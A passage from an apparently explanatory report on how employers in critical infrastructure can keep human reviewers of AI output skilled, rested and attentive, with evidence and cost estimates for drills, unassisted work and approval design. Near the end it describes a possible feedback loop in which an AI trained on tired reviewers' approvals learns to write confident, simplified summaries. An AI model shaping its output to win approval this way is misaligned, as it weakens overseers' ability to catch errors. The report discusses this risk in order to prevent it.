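Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. The best experimental evidence for this comes from a flight simulation in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996). People watched an automated engine display while doing other tasks by hand, and at first everyone detected few of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes. When the automation took over again, they caught significantly more failures than people who had never done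 the monitoring themselves.

Ten minutes is too short to restore a lost skill, so the break probably improved people's attention. The result is therefore good evidence for alternating between work with and without AI during a shift, but weak evidence that a monthly day without AI would preserve an engineer's expertise.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they still did plenty of work without AI. If the fall came from a loss of skill or effort, unassisted work alone didn't prevent it. The Norwegian trial found no significant decline, so it's unclear whether unassisted work is enough.

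Unassisted work would probably teach people more if they found out afterwards what they had missed. An engineer could check a valve procedure without AI, then compare the results with the automated checker's findings. Where they differ, the engineer or the checker has made a mistake, and staff can learn something about how reliable both are.

Rotation can also mean moving people between jobs, which gives reviewers a rest from monotonous checking and lets more people learn each task. But it needs enough people qualified for each job, and five reviewers who each specialise in a different system can't easily swap places. An engineer who moves every few months may also never learn one plant's peculiarities. No trial has shown that job rotation improves the detection of AI errors in infrastructure.

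### Running a service without AI for several days

A one-hour drill doesn't show whether an organisation could manage without AI for a week. Over several days, staff get tired, unfinished work builds up, and people discover that the only current copy of a diagram is in the system they have switched off.

In December 2015, a cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid cut electricity to about 225,000 customers, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, by the security organisations E-ISAC and SANS. The power companies restored service within hours by sending people to operate the equipment by hand, and then ran their networks with reduced automation. They had lost ordinary control software, not AI, but the case shows that a grid can recover without its usual computers if enough people know how to operate the substations manually.

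Organisations could run exercises in which operators work without the AI, modelled on emergency exercises. A grid company might start with a quiet weekend and keep the AI running where only a supervisor can see its output. The supervisor could stop the exercise if the AI detected a danger that the operators had missed. Longer exercises could follow in busier seasons, though a company should never switch off a useful safety tool during a storm just for practice.

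In the engineering office from the earlier example, the five reviewers need 8 hours per document with automated checks and 20 without them. In a normal week of 150 working hours without the checks, they would review about 7 documents instead of nearly 19, and catching up afterwards would take about 90 hours. No published trial has tested whether people find more errors after such an exercise, but even one week would show how large the backlog would be and which tasks nobody could do without the automated checks.

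### First drafts for trainees

An employer could also reserve some first drafts for trainees. A junior engineer would write a procedure or a section of a hazard analysis without AI, then compare it with an AI draft and discuss the differences with a senior colleague. The comparison would show the trainee what AI tends to get wrong.

No trial in infrastructure has tested whether trainees learn to check documents better by writing them without AI. The nearest evidence is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which programmers learned more without AI, although a few who used it did well by asking about the code it had written. Trainees may therefore not need to write every kind of document themselves.

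### Designing the reviewer's job

Mitchell and colleagues also propose changing how AI systems ask for approval. An agent might have to stop before any step with serious consequences and offer several options instead of one recommendation. For less important steps, it could work within agreed limits and present its changes as a batch.

These ideas partly conflict. Each additional stop gives the reviewer a chance to catch an error, but after 100 routine approvals the reviewer may approve without reading. The best design is probably a few well-chosen stops. For example, an AI that prepares a switching plan for a grid could make its calculations freely but need approval before opening a breaker. Choosing the right stops takes the same knowledge of risk as deciding which documents an office should check fully.

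Employers could look for signs of tired or careless reviewing, such as approvals that get quicker while the work gets harder. These signs are ambiguous because reviewers also get quicker with experience. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a document open while they drink coffee. Planted errors are better evidence because they show whether the reviewer found them.

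Changing incentives would cost less. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing targets that reward fast approval and not letting people decide on approvals they benefit from. Even an independent checker has a reason to hurry if their manager counts completed documents.

The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer uses people's approvals to train an AI, and tired reviewers approve whatever is easiest to read, the AI may learn to write confident, simplified summaries. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely. The paper doesn't show that this has happened at any plant. An operator could reduce the risk by forbidding the supplier to train on approvals that nobody has independently checked.

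Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect these problems to disappear as users adapt to AI, much as users learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt, and that an agent acts on the user's authority, whereas a search engine supplies information for the user to evaluate. They are right about that difference, but some of their evidence for lasting mental decline comes from users' own accounts and from brain measurements of people writing essays. Such evidence is a poor guide to how an engineer checks a cooling system.

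Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but they don't expect these to solve the problem, as others do. An explanation can itself be wrong, and improving what reviewers see on screen does not fix tiredness or bad management.

### What would these practices cost?

The table shows the estimated yearly cost of these practices at the same office, which has five reviewers and four trainees. The amounts of practice are illustrative because no study has established how much people need.

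| Practice | Yearly cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hour initial assessment of 125 critical documents | 250 reviewer hours | Tested in other fields: less reliance on wrong advice, but also less agreement with right advice |
| Two days of drills with AI failures per reviewer | 80 reviewer hours, plus preparation | Tested in small simulator studies and borrowed from aviation |
| One document a month per reviewer without automated checks | 720 reviewer hours | Short-term benefit tested in a flight simulation; lasting benefit untested |
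| Rotation between jobs | Extra training and staff | Untested for finding AI errors |
| One week without AI | 90 reviewer hours | Borrowed from emergency exercises; untested as a way to preserve skill |
| Four handwritten drafts per trainee | 1,520 trainee hours | Untested in infrastructure; mixed results from programming |

None of these practices is proven for people who check AI output in critical infrastructure. The case for adopting failure drills now is the strongest, because they are cheap and the experiments found effects in the same direction. Initial assessments are also worth using for critical documents. Employers that introduce the more expensive practices should try them in some teams first to find out whether they work.

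The practices take 2,660 hours in total, excluding rotation and the preparation of drills. AI saves the office about 35,600 hours of drafting on its original 375 documents, so the practices would use about 7% of the saving. However, 1,140 of the hours come from the five reviewers, or 15% of their checking time. The office saves enough time to cover the practices, but it may need a sixth reviewer.

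The employer would pay for most of this at first. A power or water company with regulated prices could pass the cost to its customers if the regulator agreed. The regulator would have to treat hours of practice as a legitimate expense, because otherwise a company that cut practice would look more efficient. Suppliers could pay for part of the work by building initial assessments and failure drills into their software, though they would probably charge more for it.

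Employers have the least reason to pay for training when the trainees will go on to work for other companies. An industry levy would spread that cost. Engineering construction companies in Great Britain already pay one to the Engineering Construction Industry Training Board, which uses the money to support training. A similar levy could fund a payment to the company that trained each person who passed a test without AI, regardless of where that person later worked.
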